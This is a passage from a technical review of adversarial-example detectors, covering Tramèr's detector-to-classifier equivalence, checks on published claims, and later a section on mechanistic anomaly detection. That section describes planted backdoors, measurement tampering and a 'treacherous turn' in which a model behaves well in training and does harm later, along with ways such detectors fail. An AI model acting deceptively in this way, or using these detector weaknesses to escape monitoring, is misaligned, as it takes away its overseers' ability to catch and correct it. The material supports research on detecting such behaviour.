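KoALA's detection rates are hard to judge without running stronger attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) offers a check that needs only the published figures. Anyone with a detector that withstands every attack within some budget can use it to build a classifier that withstands every attack within half that budget. If no known classifier comes close to the accuracy that the detector's figures imply at half the budget, those figures are probably wrong.

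### Risk with and without rejection

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one program that either outputs a label or rejects the input. The program's risk is the share of clean images it fails to label correctly, so rejecting a clean image counts as an error.

For a classifier that can't reject, the robust risk at budget ε is the share of images that at least one allowed change causes it to mislabel. For a program that can reject, the robust risk with detection is the share of images for which at least one of these is true:

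- the program mislabels or rejects the clean image;
- some change within the budget makes the program output a wrong label.

Rejecting a changed image does not add to the risk. The first condition prevents a program from scoring well by rejecting everything. Robust accuracy with rejection is one minus this risk.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's first theorem states that if a detector has risk α and robust risk with detection β at budget ε, then there is a classifier with risk at most α and robust risk at most β at budget ε/2.

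1. Run the detector on the input. If it outputs a label, output the same label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for a point that the detector accepts, and output that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, output a random label.

Suppose inputs are single numbers, with a clean example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 10. A detector outputs A below 1 and B above 9, and rejects everything from 1 to 9. It withstands a budget of 8 because moving the class A example anywhere between −8 and 8 never produces the label B.

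The constructed classifier should withstand a budget of 4. If an attacker moves 0 to 4, the detector rejects the result, and the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only accepted points in that range are labelled A, so the classifier correctly answers A. If the attacker moves 0 to 6, the classifier searches from 2 to 10, where the only accepted points are labelled B, so it answers incorrectly. The guarantee therefore covers only half of the detector's budget of 8.

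The general proof starts with a clean image x on which the detector is robust at budget ε. An attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to z. If the detector outputs a label for z, the label is correct because z is within ε of x. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches within ε/2 of z for a point the detector accepts. The search always succeeds because x is such a point. Any point it finds is within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so the detector's label for that point is correct. The classifier can therefore fail only on images where the detector also fails.

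Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid word into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid word. Clean images are like the valid words, and the attack is like the noise that flips bits.

The grey image from the discussion of budgets is another example. No classifier can be robust on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, but a detector can, because it can reject the grey image. The theorem then implies only that a classifier robust at 0.25 exists, and at that budget black and white pixels remain distinguishable.

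This classifier is impractical because the search is too large. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to four whole grey levels in either direction, each has nine options, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. Gradient methods could look for an accepted point, but a failed search wouldn't prove that none exists.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes penalizing a model for rejecting slightly changed inputs, which would remove the need for a search. If rejecting any change smaller than ε/2 counts as an error, a model that makes no errors on an image or its changed versions correctly labels all inputs within that distance of the image.

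### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, the second theorem shows that a classifier with robust risk β at budget ε/2 can be converted into a detector whose risk and robust risk with detection, at budget ε, are both at most β. The detector runs the classifier, then searches for a point within ε/2 of the input that gets a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one.

In the example on the line, a classifier that switches from A to B at 5 withstands perturbations of up to 4 on both clean points. The new detector rejects everything within 4 of the switch, from 1 to 9, so it is the same as the original detector.

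Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to z, and the classifier mislabels z. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is robust at x, so it labels the midpoint correctly. The detector then rejects z because the midpoint is nearby and has a different label. Tramèr states the theorem for any measure of distance, but the proof requires a midpoint, which the L-infinity and L2 norms provide and some other measures don't.

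With this construction, the detector's accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 8/255, it would fall from about 87% to at most 44%.

Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier has a provable accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, which by the theorem implies a slow detector with the same provable accuracy at 8/255. A separately designed and much faster certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255. When both budgets are doubled, the classifier's accuracy is 33% and the faster detector's is 32%.

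Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider that Tramèr's construction requires too much computation to deploy, and replace the search with a calculation. Their detector computes the classifier's margin, the gap between its two largest outputs, and rejects every input whose margin is small. If the margin can change only at a limited rate as the input changes, an adversarial example within the budget must have a small margin, because the clean image is nearby, on the other side of the decision boundary.

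The guarantee requires a valid limit on how fast the outputs can change. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues use an estimate instead and can certify only some detections. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 0.5, one version of the detector rejected 93.6% of clean images. With an adversarially trained network, it rejected 32.2% of them and still caught at least 99% of attacks. As the theorem suggests, the detector became usable only when the classifier became more robust.

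### Fourteen published detectors

Suppose a paper reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first theorem then implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the best classifier Tramèr knew of that used no outside data, and it reached about 79% at 4/255. A paper reporting a classifier with 90% would attract close scrutiny, and Tramèr argues that the detector deserves the same.

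Most papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy with rejection, but Tramèr derives a minimum for it from other figures:

robust risk with detection ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + classifier's clean error.

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false positive rate of up to 20%, missed up to 19% of attacks at an L2 budget of 4.0, and used a classifier with a 5% error rate. These rates add up to 44%, which may count some images more than once, so the claimed accuracy with rejection is at least 56%. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had 10% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.0. Tramèr left out papers that report only AUROC, because it doesn't give the false positive and detection rates at a single threshold.

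Of the 14 published detectors in the survey, 12 had claimed results that imply a classifier more robust than any known one. The results for the LID detector of Ma and colleagues imply 99% robust accuracy on MNIST at an L2 budget of 2.1, where the best classifier had 72%. Those for the PCA detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel imply 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, where the best classifier had 30%. Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art, but this is too strong for some of them. The implied accuracy was 7% against 5% for one ImageNet detector, and 43% against 36% for the detector of Feinman and colleagues. The implied accuracies are minimums, so the gaps may be larger.

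Several of these detectors were already known to fail, including some of the ten that Carlini and Wagner retested in 2017. Tramèr argues that this check would have raised doubts about them before anyone designed an attack against them.

### The comparison in 2026

The best classifiers have improved since then. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at 8/255 had 73.71% accuracy under attack, up from 66.56% in 2021, and 93.68% on clean images. The network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). A modified version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest figure in *VanillaBench*, but a stronger attack lowered it to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports a network outside the ranking that did slightly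 better than the top entry, with 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images.

RobustBench doesn't report accuracy at 4/255, but a network's accuracy there must lie between its accuracy at 8/255 and its clean accuracy. The older models allow a rough estimate. Rebuffi and colleagues' largest networks trained without outside data have about 64% accuracy at 8/255 and 88.5% on clean images, so Tramèr's 79% at 4/255 is about three fifths of the way from the lower figure to the higher. The same proportion gives 86% to 88% for the two newest networks. A detector with 90% at 8/255 would still imply record accuracy at 4/255, but no longer by a wide margin.

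The older claims still look implausible. The table covers the four CIFAR-10 detectors in the survey with L-infinity budgets. The last column gives an upper limit on the accuracy of any of the 2026 networks at half the detector's budget. Accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so this limit is the best clean accuracy for the first two rows and the best accuracy at 8/255 for the other two.

| Detector | Budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget, 2022 | Upper limit, 2026 |
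|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | 4/255 | 96% or more | 85% | 95.8% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | 8/255 | 66% or more | 79% | 95.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | 20/255 | 81% or more | 59% | 75.0% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | 26/255 | 80% or more | 44% | 75.0% |

Three of the four claimed results imply better classification performance than the best classifiers of 2026 can achieve. The result for Ma and Liu's detector is the least certain, because networks trained specifically for a budget of 2/255 might do better than those classifiers.

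Human performance sets another limit. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their network got wrong. Some of the attacks had changed what the picture appeared to show. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy at 8/255 would be 90.46%. By the theorem, a detector with 95% accuracy at 16/255 would imply that a classifier exists that beats people at 8/255. The limit is approximate because the study is small and the attacks targeted this one network.

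### Why a high AUROC on PGD doesn't contradict the theorem

The theorem concerns the worst change within the budget, so an image counts as a failure if even one point within that budget gets past the detector with a wrong label. A fixed PGD attack tests only the points it reaches, and it doesn't look for ones that the detector accepts.

The Mahalanobis detector's near-perfect AUROC on ImageNet images perturbed with PGD can be correct without implying that a classifier robust at half the perturbation budget exists, because the test covered only a few of the points within the full budget.

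Many of the 14 papers in the survey tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as approximations of the worst case. This is fair when a paper presents its detector as a defence against all attacks, but the theorem doesn't apply to the narrower claim that a detector recognises PGD images.

### Data or computing time

Even a correct worst-case result would imply only a slow robust classifier. Such classifiers may be easy to build if speed doesn't matter, so a strong detector would not be surprising. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because training data seems to limit robustness more than computing time does. Turning the detector into a classifier requires no data beyond what the detector used.

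Tramèr gives two main pieces of evidence. First, earlier researchers had proved that, for an artificial task whose classes follow Gaussian distributions, robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. Second, adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so they have enough capacity to fit those images, but their robustness fails to generalise to new ones. Tramèr adds that the constructed classifier uses its unlimited computing time only to search around each input, which is probably less useful than unlimited time for training.

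Later experiments confirm that training data affects robustness. Wu and colleagues trained the same network for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and computer-generated images. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.9% with only the real CIFAR-10 images to 73.8% with 90% generated images.

But the generated images also weaken the argument, because computers made them, so computing time can partly replace real photographs. RobustBench doesn't list the top network as using extra data, although its training included 300 million synthetic images. More computing time also helps directly, as Wu and colleagues raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 74.97% with a larger network and 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000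 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

All of this computing goes into training, whereas Tramèr's classifier does its extra computing when it receives an image. There is less evidence about that approach, partly because Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench any classifier that runs an optimisation loop on each input, since standard attacks can't test it reliably. The RobustBench ranking therefore can't show how robust a classifier like Tramèr's might be. Croce and colleagues say such defences often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust.

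In theory, whether a defence exists can depend on computing power. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) show that when an attacker's and a defender's computing resources differ by a quadratic factor, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools every defender in a class. Tramèr acknowledges artificial tasks for which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard. Tramèr's theorem doesn't show that detectors for those tasks are hard to learn, because it would turn such detectors only into slow classifiers.

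The check therefore gives reason to doubt a detector's claimed success but doesn't disprove it. It is most convincing when the gap is large and the detector is simple, because it would be strange if a basic statistical test on a network's features, plus a search, outperformed a decade of work on robust training.

### A verifier tested against detector-aware attacks

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) reports figures that pass the check. Its detector is a second network called a verifier. The original classifier chooses a label, and the verifier computes its own probability for that label. The system rejects the image if this probability is below the threshold for that class, which is set to reject about 5% of clean images.

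The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the original label by training on attacks designed against both networks. Activation signatures help make these training attacks harder, but the finished detector doesn't use them. A signature is a set of up to 256 activations in the classifier's late layers, chosen because they separate real members of a class from attacks that imitate it.

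Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the system with three detector-aware L-infinity attacks at 8/255. The table gives the result for the most successful attack on each dataset, and the last column shows the result of Tramèr's sum. STL-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Dataset | Classifier's clean error | Clean images rejected | Successful attacks accepted | Accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
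| CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 5.6% | 57.5% | 30% |
| SVHN | 3.3% | 5.1% | 56.9% | 35% |
| STL-10 | 25.7% | 5.3% | 51.3% | 18% |

The CIFAR-10 result is not suspicious, because it implies a classifier with about 30% accuracy at 4/255, far below the 79% already possible in 2022. The true worst-case accuracy may be even lower, since each attack targeted one chosen wrong class and an attacker could try all nine. Against an L2 attack with a budget of 3.0, the system accepted 95.6% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, and the sum exceeds 100%.

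The experiments also support Tramèr's suspicion of simpler detectors. On CIFAR-10, attacks designed against a simplified Mahalanobis detector, which ignores how features vary together, all evaded it. Three other detectors, which used the classifier's confidence, energy score or activations, accepted at least 98% of the attacks designed against them.

Training against detector-aware attacks accounted for most of the improvement. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, removing this training raised the share of accepted attacks from 53.8% to 99.8%. Removing the signatures slightly improved detection, lowering the share of PGD attacks the verifier accepted from 57.2% to 51.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images.

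This training is a form of adversarial training, so the verifier is a fairly robust classifier. The two-network system can therefore be compared with a robust classifier used alone, which counts as a program that never rejects. The system's accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 can't be much above 40%, even allowing for images that the sum counts twice. RobustBench lists a network of the same type, a ResNet-18, with 52.48% accuracy under attack at the same budget and 85.71% on clean images. The two-network system correctly labels and accepts at least 87% of clean images, so it is a point or two better on those but more than ten points worse under attack. Part of that loss may arise because Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the verifier on only half of the training images.

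## Adversarial images as a test for mechanistic anomaly detection

Most of the detectors described so far protect a classifier from attackers. Some AI safety researchers also test detectors on attacked images, but they want to notice when a model produces an output for an unusual reason, even if the output looks normal. They call this mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD).

### Normal and unusual reasons

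The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies advanced AI safety, introduced mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of extracting information that a model has but its output doesn't reveal.) Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber is about to swap it for a fake between two video frames, a good model predicts the same picture for a different reason. The prediction alone can't distinguish the two cases, but the model's internal calculations might.

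Suppose a model adds two internal values, *a* and *b*, and predicts a diamond if the total exceeds 2. On every trusted input, *a* is about 3 and *b* is about 0. A new input with *a* = 0 and *b* = 3 has the same total and gets the same prediction, but no trusted input produced that prediction through *b*. A detector with access to both values can flag the input.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC points out that a model can process a strange input normally, or an innocent-looking input abnormally. A mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) method should flag only the abnormal processing.

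In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and colleagues describe a mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) task as a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour counts as normal, and a set of untrusted inputs. The detector learns from the trusted inputs and sometimes has access to untrusted ones too, but it gets no labels showing which of those are anomalous. With such labels, the task would become ordinary classification. A Mahalanobis detector fitted only to clean images doesn't use these labels, but Lee and colleagues' full version does.

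Jenner and colleagues hope to catch two kinds of failure. One is measurement tampering, as in the vault, where an AI system makes the sensors show a good result that isn't real. The other is a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal, then does harm once it can succeed. Part of the explanation for the model's output would then be that the attempt could work, which was never true in training. ARC notes that an alarm would let people shut the model down and retrain it on the case that triggered it, although in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

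Both hopes depend on what counts as a reason. If the definition is broad, a treacherous model always acts for the same reason, to pursue its own goal, so the detector finds no change when the model starts to misbehave, whereas a narrow definition makes every new situation a new reason and causes the detector to flag harmless inputs. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted definition exists and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes a related practical obstacle. Current tools can identify which learned patterns are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are.

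### Backdoors and attacked images

ARC proposed testing MAD methods on planted backdoors. To plant one, an attacker typically adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained network handles ordinary images correctly but gives the wrong label to any image with the trigger. The experimenter knows that the network has a second mechanism and can count how often a detector finds it. ARC noted that the test could become quite difficult if the defender had to commit to a detector before the attacker chose how to insert the backdoor.

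Jenner and colleagues saw a weakness in this test. A backdoored network learns its bad behaviour in training, whereas the main worry about a treacherous model is that it would do harm without any training on harmful examples. This difference affects which methods look good on the test. Further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors but makes little sense against a treacherous turn, because the trusted data is more of the normal training data.

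PGD images avoid this weakness because an ordinary classifier misclassifies them without being trained to. Jenner and colleagues therefore suggested that adversarial examples might be a better stand-in, though they hoped someone would find an even better one.

| | Planted backdoor | PGD images | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted inputs | Clean images | Clean images | Normal training data |
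| Anomalous inputs | Images with the trigger | Attacked images | Situations where harm could succeed |
| Bad behaviour in training | Yes | No | No |
| Giveaway in the input itself | Usually | Faint noise | Possibly none |
| Second mechanism known to exist | Yes | No | No |

The faint noise is a serious drawback because a Fourier detector can recognise PGD images at 8/255 without any access to the classifier. In ARC's terms, the detector has found an unusual input but provides no evidence about how the classifier processed it. A treacherous turn might leave no such trace in the input, so a method could succeed on PGD images and still be useless for detecting a treacherous turn.

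### Tasks and detectors in cupbearer

*cupbearer*, a Python library for MAD experiments, keeps tasks and detectors separate. A task supplies the model and the data, while a detector learns what is normal and scores new inputs. Both follow a fixed interface, so researchers can run a new detector on the existing tasks or try the existing detectors on a new task.

An early release of *cupbearer* includes an MNIST example. The trigger is a white pixel in the top left corner, and the network learns to label any digit that has it as a zero. A Mahalanobis detector trains on clean digits and then scores a mixture of clean and triggered ones. The example is useful for learning the software but weak as a test of MAD. The trigger sits in the border that revealed attacks to Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, so a rule that checked one pixel would detect it nearly perfectly without using the network.

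The instructions also suggest a random-noise control like the one described earlier for PGD tests. The user checks that the same detector doesn't flag digits with random noise, which the network never learned to treat as a trigger.

### EleutherAI's image experiment

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, had been testing MAD methods on language models and tried the same detectors on attacked images in an exploratory experiment. The detectors scored each image using either the Mahalanobis distance of a layer's activations from those on trusted data or attribution, which measures how much each part of the network contributes to the output.

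The direct way to measure a contribution is to replace an activation with its average over the trusted inputs, rerun the rest of the network and record how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change from the gradient:

change in output ≈ (average activation − actual activation) × gradient of the output for that activation.

This is the linear approximation behind FGSM, applied to activations instead of pixels. One backward pass gives the estimates for every activation, and the detector then checks them for unusual patterns.

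An input can have a large Mahalanobis distance but a normal attribution score. Take a layer with two unrelated features, *a* and *b*, and an output of 3*a* that ignores *b*. On trusted inputs, *a* has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and *b* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01. A new input has *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.5. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.04 + 25, or about 25, almost all from *b*. The estimated effects are (1 − 1.2) × 3 = −0.6 for *a* and zero for *b*, so its attribution score is not unusual.

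Attribution is closer to the aim of MAD because it ignores activity that doesn't affect the output, but this may make it worse at detecting attacked images. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the Mahalanobis detector works largely by picking up activity with little information about the class. EleutherAI's attribution score for images also used only the top principal components of the activations, which leaves out the low-variance directions where Kamoi and Kobayashi found much of the evidence of an attack.

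On a standard classifier, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer, and the accuracy of the attribution score varied greatly between layers. On a robust classifier, the Mahalanobis score did no better than chance, while the attribution score did marginally better than chance, fairly consistently across layers. EleutherAI did not test whether an attacker could evade either detector.

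EleutherAI's account of the experiment doesn't give the attack, budget or success rate, and neither do the instructions for EleutherAI's version of *cupbearer*, which cover only the language-model task. The 0.8 is hard to interpret without the attack and budget. It would be ordinary for PGD at 8/255 or for DeepFool, since the Mahalanobis detector did about as well on both in the CIFAR-10 tests by Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, but more impressive for PGD at 1/255. Without the success rate, readers also can't tell how much failed attacks affected the figure.

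The results also depend on the layer, which adds another uncertainty because choosing the layer with the best AUROC requires the test labels.

According to a short summary that accompanied the results, existing techniques can catch attacks on image classifiers fairly easily. That is a generous description of an AUROC of 0.8. If the clean and attacked scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC would catch about 32% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and about 13% at 1%. The summary also omits that the same technique failed on the robust classifier.

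### Why the robust classifier might be different

EleutherAI doesn't explain the result on the robust classifier. Failed attacks may have contributed, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation unless very few attacks succeeded. EleutherAI labels the network Carmon2019Unlabeled, the name of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench, and many attacks on such networks don't change the predicted label. But if a third of the attacks succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.8 on those and 0.5 on the rest, the combined AUROC would still be 0.6.

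Adversarial training may also remove the signal that the Mahalanobis score relies on. It trains a network to respond to attacked images much as it responds to clean ones, so the noise may barely change the hidden layers' activations. Lorenz's frequency detector identified attacks on another adversarially trained network almost perfectly, so the noise was still detectable in the pixels. If it has little effect on a robust network's activations, a detector that uses only activations would miss attacks that could be detected from the pixels.

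Scoring the successful attacks separately would help decide between these explanations. If the AUROC on those alone were well above 0.5, failed attacks would account for much of the result. If it stayed at 0.5, the network would probably be processing even the successful attacks in a way that gives them normal Mahalanobis scores.

The small advantage of the attribution score might be due to chance. EleutherAI doesn't report the number of images. With 100 attacked and 100 clean images, a useless detector's AUROC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.04. Similar results at several layers are some evidence of a real effect, but weaker than they seem, because every layer processes the same images and an unrepresentative sample can raise all the scores together.

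### Whether the mechanism is anomalous

Chance performance on the robust classifier might even be the correct result. A MAD method should not flag an attacked image if the network processes it in the usual way, and one influential account of adversarial examples implies that networks often process them that way.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Suppose a faint texture gives an average of 0.3, and an attack can lower it by 0.5. The texture helps with clean images, but under attack its average becomes −0.2, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so the network learns the texture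 along with features people recognise, such as ears or a tail.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether attacks exploit patterns that occur in real images of the target class. Each training image was given a small adversarial change that made a standard classifier predict a chosen target class, and was then labelled with that class. For example, an image that looks to a person like a slightly noisy dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified unmodified test images with good accuracy. The adversarial change was the only consistent link between the training images and their labels, so the changes towards "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in real cat images.

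If so, the classifier labels an attacked image of a dog "cat" for one of its usual reasons. The combination of features is still unusual, because the fragile ones point to a cat while the robust ones point to a dog, and a detector can notice that. In the earlier example of two features that normally rise and fall together, the point (1, −1) had a high Mahalanobis score although neither value was unusual alone. The field doesn't yet have a definition of mechanistic anomaly that settles whether an odd combination of normal mechanisms counts as one.

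A robust classifier relies less on fragile features. An attack that still succeeds has to work mainly through robust ones, and its effect on the activations may resemble natural variation between images. On this account, the Mahalanobis score fails because there is little abnormal activity to detect.

Other researchers dispute parts of this account, and their alternatives change what a detector should find. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small pieces of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make the mechanism even more ordinary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.

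Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than fragile features, and cite some that another researcher built without them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. These look much more like the anomalies that MAD is meant to find. A set of PGD images may contain both kinds. The usual labels record only whether an image was attacked, so a detector that found every bug and correctly ignored the fragile-feature examples would get a mediocre AUROC.

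Backdoors don't have this problem, because the experimenter put the second mechanism there. With attacked images, we can't be certain that a second mechanism exists, but nobody trained the failure into the network, so using both tests is better than using either alone.

Attacked images also differ from the vault in that the classifier's output is wrong. In a discussion of the proposal by Jenner and colleagues, a reader suggested testing language models with optimised prompts that make the model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. A respondent agreed that these should count as anomalous, since the answer no longer depends on the question, but said the case is less clear when 170 happens to be correct, because the normal mechanism may also be at work. Wrong answers, the respondent added, may be much easier to detect. An image version of the test could run PGD with the sign reversed to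 raise the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The output would then be right, as in the vault, but partly because of the added pattern.

### Methods aimed at the mechanism

Pai, Carranza and colleagues (2023), in *FACADE*, proposed to look for adversarial mechanisms directly. Their method would work with circuits, which are parts of a network's chain of calculations that carry out some function, and it would need no examples of attacks. It has four steps:

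1. Group the activations in the middle of the network into clusters, called pseudoclasses. A setting controls how fine the groups are.
2. Use automated tools to find the circuits that form each cluster and pass it on.
3. Measure how the shape of each cluster, such as its radius or number of dimensions, changes along those circuits.
4. Build a probability distribution over circuits from their contribution to these changes, and treat the outliers as possibly adversarial.

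Pai and colleagues call this a "blue sky" approach and report no experiments, so the robustness gains they expect are speculation. The fragile-features account gives one reason to doubt the approach, because if attacks mostly work through circuits that clean images also use, those circuits won't be outliers, however well the four steps work.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) implements a detector that makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records the loss on each input after each change. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. For example, if three changes give a trusted image losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, a test image with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with it, and a test image with losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 has a correlation of −0.5. The detector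 flags inputs whose losses correlate weakly with those of the trusted set. It has no true label for a test input, so it computes the loss against the network's own prediction.

Keenan and colleagues tested their methods mainly on backdoors. They rated each defence from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for stopping more attacks and losing less accuracy on clean images. Their best method without access to a whole batch of test inputs averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. They chose the threshold that gave the highest rating in each test, which a real user could not do without labels.

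Keenan and colleagues also ran clean images, images with a trigger, targeted PGD images and images of house numbers through one backdoored CIFAR-10 network, and drew a map that places inputs with correlated losses close together. The inputs clustered mainly by class, and within each class the clean and PGD images formed separate groups. This fits the idea that attacked images share part of a normal mechanism but not all of it. They call the evidence preliminary, and the map doesn't give a detection rate.

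The theory explains the backdoor results better than the adversarial-image result. A backdoor must not disturb the network's normal behaviour, so it should depend on combinations of weights that can change without affecting clean images. An adversarial attack on an ordinary network has no such hidden mechanism, and if it exploits fragile features, it depends on weights that clean images also use.

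### Known answers and poor stand-ins

A benchmark needs cases where the experimenter knows the right answer. Jenner and colleagues worry that all such cases might be poor stand-ins for the real ones, and that this might be hard to check. They suggest using many benchmarks, each with a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. Researchers can also make a benchmark harder, for instance by attacking the detector.

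EleutherAI's work on language models shows how demanding that standard is. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named one like Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with Alice prompts, then tested whether the detectors could tell Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions.

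The table shows the AUROC averaged over the datasets. The local outlier factor compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its neighbours are. Quantum entropy, the only score here that uses the whole unlabelled test set, also accounts for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data.

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
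| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

No detector worked on every model and task, so none meets the standard of doing well on all benchmarks at once. The detectors' average AUROC on Llama was 0.932 for addition and 0.528 for judging sentiment, although the model had learned to behave differently for Bob on both tasks.

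The original task used by Johnston and colleagues also had a giveaway in the input. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the name, without using any information about how the model reached its answer. They replaced Alice and the name used in anomalous prompts with 16 names each, and kept the names in the test prompts out of the trusted data. Detection by Mahalanobis distance on Mistral then got worse or stayed the same on all but one dataset. The noise in a PGD image is a similar shortcut, but it is harder to remove because it also causes the model's error.

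The language models showed a pattern similar to the result on the robust image classifier. For some combinations of model, dataset and layer, activation scores did no better than chance while attribution scores did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. Attribution still did worse than activations overall, and simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve detection.

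## Whether detectors built on PGD examples recognise other attacks and other networks

A detector trained on PGD images may learn what all attacks have in common, or only the marks that PGD leaves, which are distinctive. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into six groups, one for clean images and one for each of five attacks, including PGD. The network was 57.5% accurate when it received only the image, and 94.2% accurate when it also received the exact change the attack had made. With both inputs, it identified 99.9% of PGD images.

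To find out whether a detector recognises attacks in general or only those it was trained on, the experimenter has to test it on attacks missing from its training data. *NeuroTrace* (2026) describes a detector that follows activity through the whole network. A version trained on six attacks at once was at least 99.75% accurate on each of them, but the paper warns that these results don't show how well it would detect unseen attacks. Three other detectors from 2026 were tested on new attacks, new kinds of image or a new network.

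### Responses to general prompts

CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, can also classify images. It compares an image with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and chooses the best match. An attack on CLIP changes the image until a wrong phrase matches best.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, look for side effects of such an attack on the picture's match with other phrases. Their detector compares each image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It condenses the 70 similarities into 43 numbers, most of which measure one of the following:

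- the level and spread of the similarities within each category;
- disagreement between prompts with related meanings;
- the Mahalanobis distance from the responses of clean images;
- the change in the responses after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast.

Suppose a clean picture has similarities of 0.28 and 0.27 with two prompts about dogs, and an attack changes these to 0.28 and 0.20. The squared difference between the two similarities rises from 0.0001 to 0.0064. A small network learns from clean and attacked images how to turn the 43 numbers into a score, while CLIP stays unchanged.

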